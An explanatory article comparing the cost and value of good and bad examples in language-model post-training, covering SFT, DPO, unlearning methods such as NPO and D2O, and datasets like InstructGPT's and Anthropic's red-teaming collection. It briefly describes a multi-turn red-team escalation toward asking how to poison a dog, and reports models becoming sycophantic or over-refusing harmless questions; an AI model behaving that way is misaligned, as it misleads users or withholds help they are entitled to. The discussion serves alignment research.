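# Are bad examples cheaper than good ones in alignment data?

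## What good and bad examples are, and how models are trained on them

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers first train it on a vast body of writing, after which it can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions helpfully or decline dangerous requests. It learns to do this in post-training, a second phase in which developers show it examples of outputs to imitate and outputs to avoid. Many people who work on alignment (getting a model's behaviour to match what its makers and users intend) believe that the outputs to avoid are much cheaper to gather. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) make this claim explicitly in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, on the grounds that testers and users find failures easily, whereas good answers often have to come from hired writers. Judging the claim requires knowing what an "example" is, because the word covers several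 different things.

### One prompt, four records

Suppose a user types, "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What can I do?" A developer could end up with any of four records for this prompt.

One kind of good example is a demonstration, an answer that a person writes or edits. If the prompt asks what to do about a neighbour's barking dog, a paid worker might advise talking to the neighbour, keeping a log of the barking and going to the local council if nothing changes. The developer stores the prompt with that answer, and the model learns to copy it.

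To make a comparison pair, the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a judge picks the better one. Suppose a user asks what to do about a noisy neighbour. Answer A is only to buy earplugs, and answer B is to bang on the neighbour's wall at three in the morning. The judge labels A "chosen" and B "rejected" because A is better than B, even though A is thin advice.

A thumbs-down gives the developer less information. Someone using a released chatbot gets the wall-banging answer, clicks the icon and leaves. The developer learns that one person disliked one output, but not what they wanted instead.

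The last record comes from red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a model behave badly so that developers can record and correct its failures. A tester opens with the innocent question about the dog, then complains that the neighbour won't listen, then asks what to put in the animal's food to keep it quiet for good. If the model names a poison in its third reply, the transcript contains a serious failure alongside two earlier replies that may be fine.

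### Good or bad, authored or elicited

A good example, or positive, is an output that the model should produce, and training pushes its probability up. A bad example, or negative, is one that the model should not produce, and training pushes its probability down. Where the text came from is a separate matter. A person writes an authored example. A model produces an elicited one, and a judge (a person or another model) labels it afterwards. All four combinations exist:

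| | Authored | Elicited |
|---|---|---|
| Good | The worker's own advice about the dog | A model's answer that a reviewer approves |
| Bad | A deliberately useless reply that a worker makes up | The wall-banging answer, the poison reply |

The usual price comparison is between good examples written by people (top left of this table) and bad examples generated by a model (bottom right), which differ in both who wrote them and whether they are good. Some of the saving may come from not having to write the examples, and a developer also gets that saving on approved model answers. The size of that saving depends on yield, the share of paid attempts that produce an example good enough to train on.

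Technical discussions of cost often compare writing answers with judging them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that relative judgments of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Lambert likewise says in *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Both points seem right, but they don't show that bad outputs are cheaper than good ones, because a judge who picks between two answers labels one as good and the other as bad.

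Where an example comes from can matter even when its label stays the same. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, built pairs to teach a small chat model at the Chinese video company Bilibili to refuse unsafe requests. For the chosen answer, they tried both refusals written by people and refusals the model produced under a special instruction. The model assigned low probability to the human-written refusals, and training on them inflated its refusal rate and damaged other abilities, so the team used the model's own. For this model, the human-written refusals were the worse choice regardless of price, though it has only 1.9 billion parameters and a larger model might tolerate them better.

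### What training does with each kind

Given a prompt $x$, a model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to an output $y$. The output is a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) $y_1, y_2, \dots$ Training changes $\theta$ in small steps to lower a number called the loss.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate demonstrations. Its loss is

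$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds about 0.1. The loss reaches its floor of zero when the model would reproduce the demonstration with certainty. Every token gets the same treatment, so a worker's clumsy phrase goes in along with the good advice.

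The most direct way to use a bad example is to flip the sign, a method known as gradient ascent:

$$L_{\text{GA}} = +\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The loss now falls as the bad output becomes less likely, and it has no lower bound. It is the logarithm of the output's probability, so it is −4.6 at a probability of one in a hundred and −9.2 at one in ten thousand. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, point out that the training pressure does not weaken once the model has effectively stopped producing the output, so the parameters keep changing and the model soon produces gibberish.

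Yao and colleagues saw this happen when they applied the method to a model with 1.3 billion parameters. After about 200 batches of harmful answers, the model still gave harmful replies. After about 1,000, it answered harmful questions with blank space or nonsense, and ordinary questions with nonsense too. Because the formula doesn't specify what should replace the bad output, they added two terms to the loss. One trains the model to give random, irrelevant answers to the harmful prompts, and the other keeps its behaviour on normal prompts close to that of the original model. This is still negative-only training, meaning that the only task signal comes from outputs marked bad, since neither term shows the model a good reply to a harmful question. Yao and colleagues regard harmless nonsense as the best result available without positive examples.

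A comparison pair supplies a second output to move towards. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as a yardstick. Call the change in an output's log-probability since the start its shift, $s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. With $y_w$ for the chosen output and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss on one pair is

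$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]\big).$$

A positive shift means that training has made an output more likely, and a negative shift means less likely. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to its starting point. Each training step makes the chosen output more likely and the rejected one less likely. The step is large while the model ranks the two in the wrong order and shrinks as the model learns the right order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

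The loss depends only on the difference between the two shifts. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training halves the probability of the earplugs answer while cutting that of the wall-banging answer to a tenth of what it was, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.616, even though the model is now less likely to give either answer. DPO guarantees a relative improvement, and the probability taken from the rejected answer may go to another output that no judge has seen.

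Methods for training on a bad output alone borrow from this design. Zhang and colleagues remove the chosen output's half of the DPO formula. The resulting loss has a lower bound, and it pushes less against the bad output as that output becomes rare. They prove that the model then moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than under gradient ascent. *The Cringe Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) instead contrasts each token of a bad output with an alternative drawn from the model's own top predictions, in effect using the model as a rough guide to what should have come next.

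The method in *KTO* (2024), short for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, suits thumbs-down feedback well because it needs only a label of desirable or undesirable on each output. In the formula as *SLIME* (2026) presents it, the two labels have separate weights, so a developer with many complaints and little praise can adjust the weights to compensate.

### A chosen answer may be a poor one

The chosen answer in a comparison pair may itself be a bad example. Lambert warns in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on post-training, that this answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternatives. OpenAI's researchers published outputs that illustrate this. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 produced lines about tasting enlightenment, while its successor, InstructGPT, produced a sober paragraph on what "some experts" believe about sock-eating.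 A judge would probably choose InstructGPT's answer, but nobody would want a model to imitate it.

A model can still learn from such pairs. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested this with a trivial, countable quality, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Their model initially averaged 5.9 headings. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO used pairs that ranked three headings above two, which indicated that more headings were better but not how many to use. It raised the average to 81.1, with the model turning almost every word into a heading.

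A more realistic test used chosen answers that all came from models weaker than the one being trained. DPO on those pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average over eight benchmarks only slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5, while SFT on the same chosen answers lowered it to 56.1. Because the effect of the same text depends so much on how it is used, a price per "good example" means little until one knows whether the developer plans to train the model to imitate the text or only to compare it with something worse.

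### Two collections from 2022

Much of the argument over cost goes back to two datasets whose methods are unusually well documented. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes one of them, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted sensitive content. The contractors wrote demonstrations for 12,725 training prompts, a figure usually rounded to 13,000.

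The contractors wrote less than that figure suggests. Of the prompts, 11,295 came from the contractors and the rest came from customers. A contractor often wrote one instruction with several worked cases, such as tweets to label as positive or negative, and the researchers then made several training items from it by sampling different subsets of the cases. Demonstrations for the contractors' own prompts averaged 38 tokens, and half had 18 or fewer. Those for customers' prompts averaged 88.

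The contractors also ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of 33,207 training prompts. Ranking four outputs yields six comparison pairs for training, and ranking nine yields 36. Ouyang and colleagues, working before DPO existed, trained a separate reward model to give each output a score $r$, with the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ averaged over the pairs from each prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to steer the language model towards high scores. This sequence is the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

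The second collection comes from a red-teaming study at Anthropic, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to behave harmfully. About 50 of them made some 80% of the attempts. A worker first described the planned attack in a sentence or so, then held a conversation, usually of one to four turns. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful. Showing two replies doubled the chances of catching a failure and produced a comparison pair at every turn. The researchers did not define "harmful" and relied on the workers' own judgement.

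Nearly half of the attempts, 17,739, targeted a 52-billion-parameter model that was prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless but had no further safety training. The researchers used the comparisons from those attempts to train a preference model that scores replies for harmlessness, then used the scores to make other models safer. The caution about chosen answers applies in reverse to the rejected ones. The interface asked workers to pick the "more harmful" reply at every turn, but they rated only about 35% of attempts as successful, so many of the rejected replies must have been harmless. Anthropic also had to gather helpfulness data through a separate interface, because a model can score well on harmlessness by refusing to help.

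### Post-training data by 2026

Both datasets are now out of date. The bilingual training recipe in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) combines 195,000 preference pairs with about 2.94 million instruction–response pairs, more than 200 times as many answers to imitate as InstructGPT had. Developers don't hire contractors to write that many. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) reports that SFT traditionally relied on data curated by people but now frequently uses synthetic data, which a model writes or labels in place of a person.

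Preference data has moved the same way. Geng and colleagues describe Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe in which strong models answer 271,000 prompts and OpenAI's GPT-4o scores the answers to form the pairs. For safety training in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the model being trained supplies its own ordinary answers and also a refusal, which a system instruction makes it write. Where code can check an answer, as in mathematics, pairs need no judge. Apart from providing preference labels, people now contribute mainly by writing prompts and working on tasks near the limit of what models can do, according to Lambert. The mix of human and AI preference labels behind the newest models is unknown.

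The old comparison between hiring a writer and quickly flagging a bad output therefore applies to a shrinking part of the work, and the disagreement now covers four questions. How much does a usable example of each kind cost, including the failed attempts? Are labels on bad outputs more reliable than labels on good ones? How much does a model learn from one example of each? Which behaviours does each kind specify? A developer could collect a thousand replies about poisoning dogs and mark them all as bad without showing how to answer the person who cannot sleep. A model trained on them might well over-refuse, declining that harmless question because it resembles the harmful one.

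## The case that bad examples are cheaper and often enough

Yao and colleagues make their argument for bad examples with small teams in mind, which can't afford to hire people to write good answers and have few processors to train on. These teams can still collect failures from users and red teamers, and software can automate much of the search for failures when a model has had no safety training. They conclude that such a team should stop harmful outputs before trying to produce good ones. They reason that harmful outputs do more damage than good outputs can make up for, because a user who gets one awful answer among hundreds may stop trusting the model at once.

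In this argument, using bad examples saves money mostly by avoiding paying people to write good ones. Yao and colleagues describe RLHF as requiring human-written outputs, which is true of InstructGPT's demonstrations but not of its rankings of model outputs. A team saves less if it would otherwise have bought rankings or had another model write its good answers.

### The three-part loss and the ordinary data it needs

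At each training step $t$, the method changes the model's parameters as follows:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \epsilon_1 \nabla L_{\text{fgt}} - \epsilon_2 \nabla L_{\text{rdn}} - \epsilon_3 \nabla L_{\text{nor}}.$$

Each gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which its loss rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss. The constants $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$ set how much each part counts.

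$L_{\text{fgt}}$ is the gradient-ascent loss on the harmful answers. It counts only the answer's tokens, because including the prompt's tokens worked much less well. After 200 batches the model was still harmful, even though its ordinary prediction loss on the harmful answers was already above 60, which looks like thorough forgetting. Yao and colleagues therefore had to keep training for three to five times as many batches.

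$L_{\text{rdn}}$ is the random-answer term, which takes its replies from an ordinary dataset. A question about hiding a body might get a reply about the population of China. The reply is useless but grammatical, and Yao and colleagues think this helps the model keep its command of language.

The term $L_{\text{nor}}$ protects behaviour on normal prompts by using KL divergence to compare the model's next-token probabilities with the original model's. Training the model to imitate ordinary answers preserved its abilities less well.

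The method therefore needs ordinary data as well as failures. The harmfulness experiments used TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions with answers. Such data is easy to get, since either a person or a machine can write it and the model doesn't have to learn anything new from it. But it should have the same format as the failures. If the harmful examples are questions and the ordinary examples are passages from books, the model can learn to produce nonsense whenever it sees a question. So a team that collects failures from a chatbot also needs ordinary chatbot conversations.

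### Better alignment at 2% of the computing time

Yao and colleagues report that their method achieved better alignment than RLHF with 2% of the computing time RLHF used. They tested this on OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, with harmful questions from the public PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. An automatic classifier judged whether each reply was harmful. "Diversity" in the table is the share of different tokens in a reply, so a reply that repeats one character scores close to zero. All figures are for harmful prompts not seen in training.

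| Training | Harmful replies | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 0.804 |
| SFT | 38% | 0.807 |
| Full RLHF | 7.5% | 0.876 |
| Gradient ascent with $L_{\text{nor}}$ | 3% | 0.101 |
| The same, plus random answers | 7% | 0.818 |
| The same, plus a fixed refusal | 3% | 0.816 |

"Better alignment" here means a lower rate of harmful replies, and a blank reply counts as a success. With gradient ascent and $L_{\text{nor}}$, most of the text was a single repeated character. In the earlier run with gradient ascent alone, the model returned only whitespace for some harmful prompts, including one about whether thin or fat people look better, which a tactful person could have answered. The same model printed the word "Answer" over and over when asked which language all Europeans speak. $L_{\text{nor}}$ is meant to prevent this kind of failure, and it largely did. With that term in place, an automatic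 quality score on ordinary questions fell only from −3.60 to −3.84.

In this experiment, random answers restored the model's language and let it match RLHF on harm, but they did not work reliably. A model twice the size and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, both trained with the same term, went back to repeating single characters on harmful prompts.

The last row of the table is the most useful for a developer. Yao and colleagues replaced the random text with one sentence, "I can't assist it", and the model gave few harmful replies while still writing readable English. That sentence is a good example, but a person wrote it only once and they reused it in training for every harmful prompt, so its cost per prompt was practically nothing. When the right response is a short refusal, good examples can be as cheap as bad ones.

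Training a model to give a fixed refusal may make it refuse normal prompts too, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge in the published version of their paper. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen in a related experiment, where they used DPO to teach a model to prefer "I don't know" to facts it was supposed to forget. Afterwards, the model said it didn't know who the first president of the United States was.

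The 2% figure covers processor time on a single graphics chip and excludes the cost of collecting data. The RLHF run it refers to included SFT, a reward model and PPO, a slow reinforcement-learning algorithm.

### Why gradient ascent can wreck a model

One cause is the persistent push that Zhang and colleagues identified. They show that it moves a simple classifier's parameters away from their starting point at a steady speed.

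It also matters where the probability goes when training makes a bad output less likely. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Lowering one probability therefore raises others, but not evenly. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which most of the freed probability goes to the output that was already most likely. The effect is stronger when the penalised output was already unlikely.

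A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose a model has four possible replies to the question about the neighbour's dog, and training takes one gradient-ascent step of size 1 on their scores to suppress the reply about poison:

| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to the neighbour | 60% | 68.3% |
| Call the council | 30% | 25.3% |
| Keep a log of the barking | 9% | 6.2% |
| Poison the dog (penalised) | 1% | 0.2% |

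The poison reply lost less than one percentage point, but the top reply gained more than eight. Most of that added probability came from two harmless alternatives. If the poison reply had started at 60%, with the others at 30%, 9% and 1%, the same step would have raised the other three.

*SPS* (2026) extends the analysis from single tokens to whole outputs, where penalising unlikely sequences concentrates probability on the most likely one. After many such steps, a model could produce little except its most likely tokens, which would fit Zhang and colleagues' observation that their model answered question after question with "narr narr narr".

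The cheapest bad examples may therefore be the most dangerous to train on in this way. Yao and colleagues point out that the harmful answers need not come from the model being trained. A team can reuse someone else's collection of harmful answers, but its own model would have been unlikely to give many of them.

### Weakening the push: NPO

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) is the method that Zhang and colleagues made from DPO by removing the chosen output. With $s(y)$ again standing for an output's shift, the loss on a bad output $y$ is

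$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\big(-\beta\, s(y)\big).$$

NPO's gradient equals the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight, $W = 2\sigma(\beta\, s(y))$. Under gradient ascent the weight would always be 1. Under NPO with $\beta = 0.1$, it starts at 1 and falls to 0.89 when the output has become ten times less likely, to 0.18 at ten billion times and to 0.02 at $10^{20}$ times. A 100-token answer becomes ten billion times less likely when the probability of each token drops by about a fifth. A larger $\beta$ makes the weight fall sooner, and NPO approaches gradient ascent as $\beta$ approaches zero.

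Zhang and colleagues proved their result about slower collapse for a simple classifier, so the evidence for language models comes from experiments. The experiments used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. A Llama 2 model first learned about all the authors, then had to forget some of them and resemble a model never trained on them. When it had to forget 10% of the authors, only one method passed a statistical test of that resemblance while preserving most of the model's other abilities. That method again used good examples, combining NPO with further training on correct answers about the remaining authors. Giving those answers more weight, up to a point, improved both the forgetting and the model's general ability.

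NPO's outputs were also far more readable, though not more truthful. When the question was what one invented author's parents did for a living, the model's answer changed to a blacksmith and a midwife from the occupational therapist and meteorologist it had learned. That is a success if the aim is to forget the author, but in a chatbot it would be a confident false answer where a developer might have wanted "I don't know".

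### Giving the model something to keep: D2O

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, deal with collapse by giving the model some of its own answers to hold on to. They had come to distrust the human-approved answers in preference datasets, some of which were themselves toxic, and wanted to use only the human labels on bad ones. Their method is Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O). For each bad answer $y_l$, the model writes $K$ answers of its own, $y_1, \dots, y_K$, and the loss is

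$$L_{\text{D2O}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s(y_i) - \alpha\, s(y_l)\Big).$$

Their experiments used this form and measured every shift against the original model. The full version allows a different baseline for the model's own answers than for the bad answer.

The formula is close to DPO's, but it replaces the chosen answer's shift with the average shift of the model's own answers. Suppose $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$. If training makes the bad answer ten times rarer and leaves the model's own answers alone, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.585. If the bad answer and the model's own answers all become ten times rarer, the loss stays at 0.693, so damaging all outputs equally doesn't reduce it. The gradient-ascent loss would fall by 2.3 in both cases. Averaging also limits the harm when one of the model's own answers is poor, since the experiments use 11 and each has only an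 eleventh of the weight.

Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. A reward model scored harmfulness (lower is better), and GPT-4 judged how often each trained model's replies beat the original's.

| Training | Harmfulness | Win rate over Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | 20.1% |
| DPO, same prompts | −1.02 | 32.4% |
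| DPO, full dataset | −3.16 | 40.2% |
| D2O | −4.27 | 61.8% |
| D2O without special instructions | 1.09 | 21.8% |
| D2O without the model's own answers | −0.91 | 34.3% |

D2O beat DPO even when DPO had 23 times as many human labels. Two human raters who compared replies to 200 prompts also found D2O's replies the least harmful. D2O's score on a general knowledge test stayed level, but its helpfulness score fell somewhat, from −11.86 to −13.17.

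The sixth row shows that this result depends heavily on the special instructions the model was given when it wrote its own answers, some of which told it to behave morally. Without those instructions, nearly all of the improvement disappeared, and the model did worse than when it was trained without any answers of its own. The likely reason is that Alpaca's normal replies to harmful prompts are often harmful, so training the model to keep them preserves the fault. The only examples D2O takes from people are bad ones, but it also relies on better answers that the model writes when given a well-chosen instruction. Those answers save on wages but add computing time. The training set contained 168,000 responses, against 28,000 for DPO on the same prompts, and Duan and colleagues list the added computation as a limitation.

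They also tried adding better answers, which the model itself had corrected and GPT-4o had filtered. On Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, this barely changed harmfulness (−15.13 to −15.35) but raised helpfulness from −2.16 to 0.78. This supports the view that bad examples provide most of the benefit if the only aim is to reduce harm.

### Most bad examples teach little

All of these methods treat one bad example much like another. Feng, Li and colleagues tested this assumption in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (2025; published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026). They drew 150 random groups of 32 bad examples, trained a Llama 2 model to unlearn each group separately and measured the change in a reward model's score. Unlearning some groups improved the model, while unlearning others made it worse.

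The reason seems to be that rejected answers can contain good advice as well as bad. In the safety dataset, unlearning usually helped when more than about 60% of a group's tokens had below-average reward, and usually hurt when fewer did. A rejected answer about a neighbour's barking dog, for example, might recommend talking to the neighbour and keeping a log of the barking before it suggests banging on the wall at night. Training against the whole answer makes the model less likely to give the sensible advice too.

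Feng and colleagues estimate the value of a bad example $x$ with

$$\Delta J \approx -\frac{\omega}{2}\, \nabla J^{\top} \nabla L_F(x),$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $L_F(x)$ is the loss for unlearning that example and $\omega$ is the weight it gets. The value is positive when the step that unlearns the example also moves the model towards higher reward. Their method, Unlearning to Align (U2A), selects the examples with the highest estimated value, trains on them, adjusts their weights and repeats. A few examples turned out to have a high value and most were close to zero.

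Selecting which bad examples to unlearn made a large difference. On the safety dataset, unlearning all of them by gradient ascent raised a Llama 3 model's reward only from −19.8 to −18.0, while U2A raised it to −7.6, close to DPO's −7.2. But by one measure, the rate of harmful answers was still 16% under U2A, compared with zero under DPO. The reward gap was also larger with Llama 2, where U2A reached −16.0 and DPO reached −8.1. On a dataset about general usefulness, U2A beat DPO with Llama 3, and adding good examples improved the result further. Feng and colleagues conclude that a model also needs to learn what to generate.

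These results weaken the economic argument. A low price per bad example matters less if most of the examples do nothing, and finding the useful ones takes a reward model, which is normally trained on comparison pairs that each include a chosen answer. The advantage in computing time has also shrunk. With the same number of examples from the safety dataset, the gradient-ascent version of U2A took 27 minutes on Llama 2, compared with an estimated 291 minutes for RLHF with PPO and 29 for DPO.

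### Cheng's argument that prohibitions converge

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, March 2026), a position paper without new experiments, gives a reason to favour bad examples that doesn't depend on their price. Cheng argues that "what is wrong with this?" and "which is better?" are different kinds of question. Whether an answer is better depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they plan to do, and these considerations affect one another. For instance, more detail helps a beginner but annoys an expert. Cheng holds that no finite set of comparisons can capture all of this.

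A prohibition is supposed to be discrete (it either applies or doesn't), independent of other prohibitions, checkable without knowing everything else that people value, and stable from one context to the next. Each new prohibition removes some possible answers and never brings any back. Cheng claims that with enough prohibitions, the remaining answers are roughly acceptable, because earlier training has already made the model competent. The argument follows Karl Popper's account of science, in which one counterexample refutes a general law but no number of confirmations proves it.

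Cheng uses this to explain sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Raters often prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their preferences teaches models to agree. Cheng expects that asking raters to identify errors instead would avoid the problem. That may help with outright mistakes, but a rater who enjoys being agreed with may also fail to notice when the agreement is an error.

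The supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. Cheng cites NPO, D2O, the work of Yao and colleagues, and a study in which only penalising wrong solutions to mathematics problems worked as well as also rewarding right ones. But NPO did best when paired with correct answers, D2O depended on elicited good answers, and KTO, which Cheng also cites, uses labels for desirable outputs as well as undesirable ones.

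### Is the list of harms finite?

Cheng's examples of prohibited behaviour include generating malware, giving instructions for violence and revealing private information. Even a finite list of such categories covers an unlimited number of outputs, so a model has to generalise from the failures it has seen to those it hasn't. In experiments, Yao and colleagues cut harmful replies to unseen prompts from 53% to 3%, which gives some grounds for optimism. However, those prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, and a new kind of attack would be a harder test.

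The premise is weakest for factual accuracy, which Cheng also wants to handle with prohibitions. Cheng's example of a checkable error is calling Paris the capital of Germany. Ruling out Paris still leaves every other wrong city, while a single good example, "Berlin", rules out all of them. Popper's asymmetry concerns general laws, and it is reversed for a question with one right answer. When Yao and colleagues trained models to unlearn false answers, they didn't expect the models to give the true ones. The models learned to recognise the type of question and mostly replied with repeated characters. On unseen questions of that type, about one reply in ten still counted as false.

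Cheng answers that the model already has a good idea of the truth, so the probability taken from errors will move to correct answers. That is plausible when the correct answer is the model's next-best guess, as it may often be in mathematics. The squeezing effect then helps, but it does harm when the model's most likely answer is itself bad. If the top reply in the dog example had been to threaten the neighbour, penalising the poison reply would have raised the threat's probability from 60% to 68%. So although a new prohibition can't, on paper, re-admit an answer already ruled out, training on it can make that answer more probable.

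### Does context leave a prohibition unchanged?

"Chocolate is poisonous to dogs" is useful to an owner whose dog has just eaten some, but dangerous to tell someone who has been asking how to permanently silence the neighbour's dog. The sentence is true in both cases, so checking the text alone cannot show whether a model should produce it.

A defender of the premise could put the context into the rule, such as "don't explain how to poison an animal to someone who has shown that they mean to do it." This version is stable but no longer easy to verify, because somebody has to judge intent. A bad example records the conversation as well as the reply, so a model could in principle learn the distinction. But to learn where the boundary lies, it would also need conversations in which giving the same information was acceptable, and a developer would have to mark those as good.

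Prohibitions also change over time. Yao and colleagues give frequent changes to platforms' content policies as one reason to want a quick way to remove behaviour. Duan and colleagues warn that the definition of a bad example is ambiguous and that overly strict training may suppress content that is appropriate in context. Cheng's premise fits best where a rule is narrow and can be applied without knowing anything about the user, such as a required format or a ban on printing a particular password.

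Cheng would use prohibitions for safety, accuracy and logical consistency, and training on preferences for helpfulness, creativity and appropriate tone, which "may resist negative specification". The two are hard to keep separate. A blank reply passes every prohibition that Cheng lists, including those against producing malware, revealing someone's address and contradicting established facts. To exclude it, a developer has to mark unhelpful replies as bad, and deciding which replies are unhelpful requires knowing who is asking and why.

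## The case for paying for good examples

Showing a model that the capital of Germany is "Berlin" gives it the right answer, whereas flagging "Paris" rules out only one wrong answer. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 1,000 possible replies, one of which is right. A demonstration identifies the right reply, which provides about 10 bits of information (the standard unit). Flagging a wrong reply raises the right one's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 999, which provides about 0.0014 bits. It would take 999 flags, each on a different wrong reply, to identify the right one.

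This exaggerates the difference. Most questions have several good answers, a model generalises from one bad reply to similar ones, and it never starts by guessing purely at random. Still, the example shows why a good answer could be worth a much higher price than a bad one.

### A thousand excellent examples

The idea that a few excellent examples are enough owes much to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a 65-billion-parameter Meta model on only 1,000 prompts and answers, with no bad examples. They wrote 200 of the answers themselves and selected most of the others from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, so much of the work was selection. Crowdworkers rated the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. In tests on a smaller model, using up to 16 times as much data brought no improvement, but filtering the data for quality did.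 Zhou and colleagues explained this with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that a model gains almost all its knowledge in pretraining (the first phase, on a vast body of text) and that later training mostly teaches it a format.

Safety was a weak point. The training set had 13 examples of how to handle a toxic or malicious request. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. In one failure, the user wanted to slip something that would "look natural" into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, and the model recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

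Meta's developers also put quality first in *Llama 2* (2023), setting aside millions of examples from other sources and getting better results with a smaller number from their own contractors. They stopped after collecting 27,540. When they checked 180 of the human answers against the model's own, the model's were often just as good, so they switched to collecting comparisons between answers, eventually more than 1.4 million. They argued that a model trained on demonstrations also learns from the worst writers and can't surpass the best ones. Llama 2 is therefore a precedent for buying good examples, and for stopping once the model's own answers are often as good.

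Later work separated style from ability. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one trained on 1,000 maths problems. On maths questions, GPT-4o as judge preferred the LIMA-style answers, although many of them were wrong. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) tested careful selection on hard maths problems. About 1,000 examples chosen for their similarity to the test questions gave a score of 33.6%, against 28.4% for a random set of the same size. Doubling the data helped more than careful selection. For software agents, which need many steps to fix a fault in a program, *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that the share of problems solved rose from 6.2% to 57.8% as the number of demonstrations grew, and began to level off only beyond about 48,000.

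By contrast, *LIMI* (2025) reports that 78 demonstrations of agents at work produced a better model than datasets up to 128 times larger. A small set seems to be enough when the model already has most of the skill and needs to learn how to present it, but it is hard to know in advance which skills those are.

### Why the chosen answer limits the result

A comparison pair contains a good example too, at least in the relative sense, so a developer who buys pairs still has to decide which half to spend money on. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue for the chosen half. They work out which model would minimise the DPO loss if the chosen and rejected answers came independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

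$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

DPO training multiplies a reply's original probability by a factor that depends on how much more often the reply appears among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers are sampled from the original model, their distribution $\pi_l$ cancels with the original model's distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, leaving only the distribution of chosen answers, $\pi_w$. The trained model therefore reproduces the chosen answers and does no better than them. Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO cannot directly make an excellent reply more likely if it appears in none of the pairs.

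The formula also shows why worse rejected answers soon stop helping. Suppose a model starts with four equally likely replies about the dog, and $\beta = 1$. The table compares two sets of rejected answers, and the second set has more replies about poison.

| Reply | Share of chosen | Share of rejected, milder set | Result | Share of rejected, harsher set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to the neighbour | 70% | 10% | 87.4% | 10% | 87.4% |
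| Buy earplugs | 28% | 30% | 11.7% | 30% | 11.7% |
| Bang on the wall | 1% | 40% | 0.3% | 20% | 0.6% |
| Poison the dog | 1% | 20% | 0.6% | 40% | 0.3% |

The harsher set of rejected answers makes no difference to the two replies that matter. Both bad replies were already rare among the chosen answers, so either set is enough to suppress them. To stop the model from recommending earplugs, a developer would need better chosen answers, or rejected answers that recommend earplugs more often.

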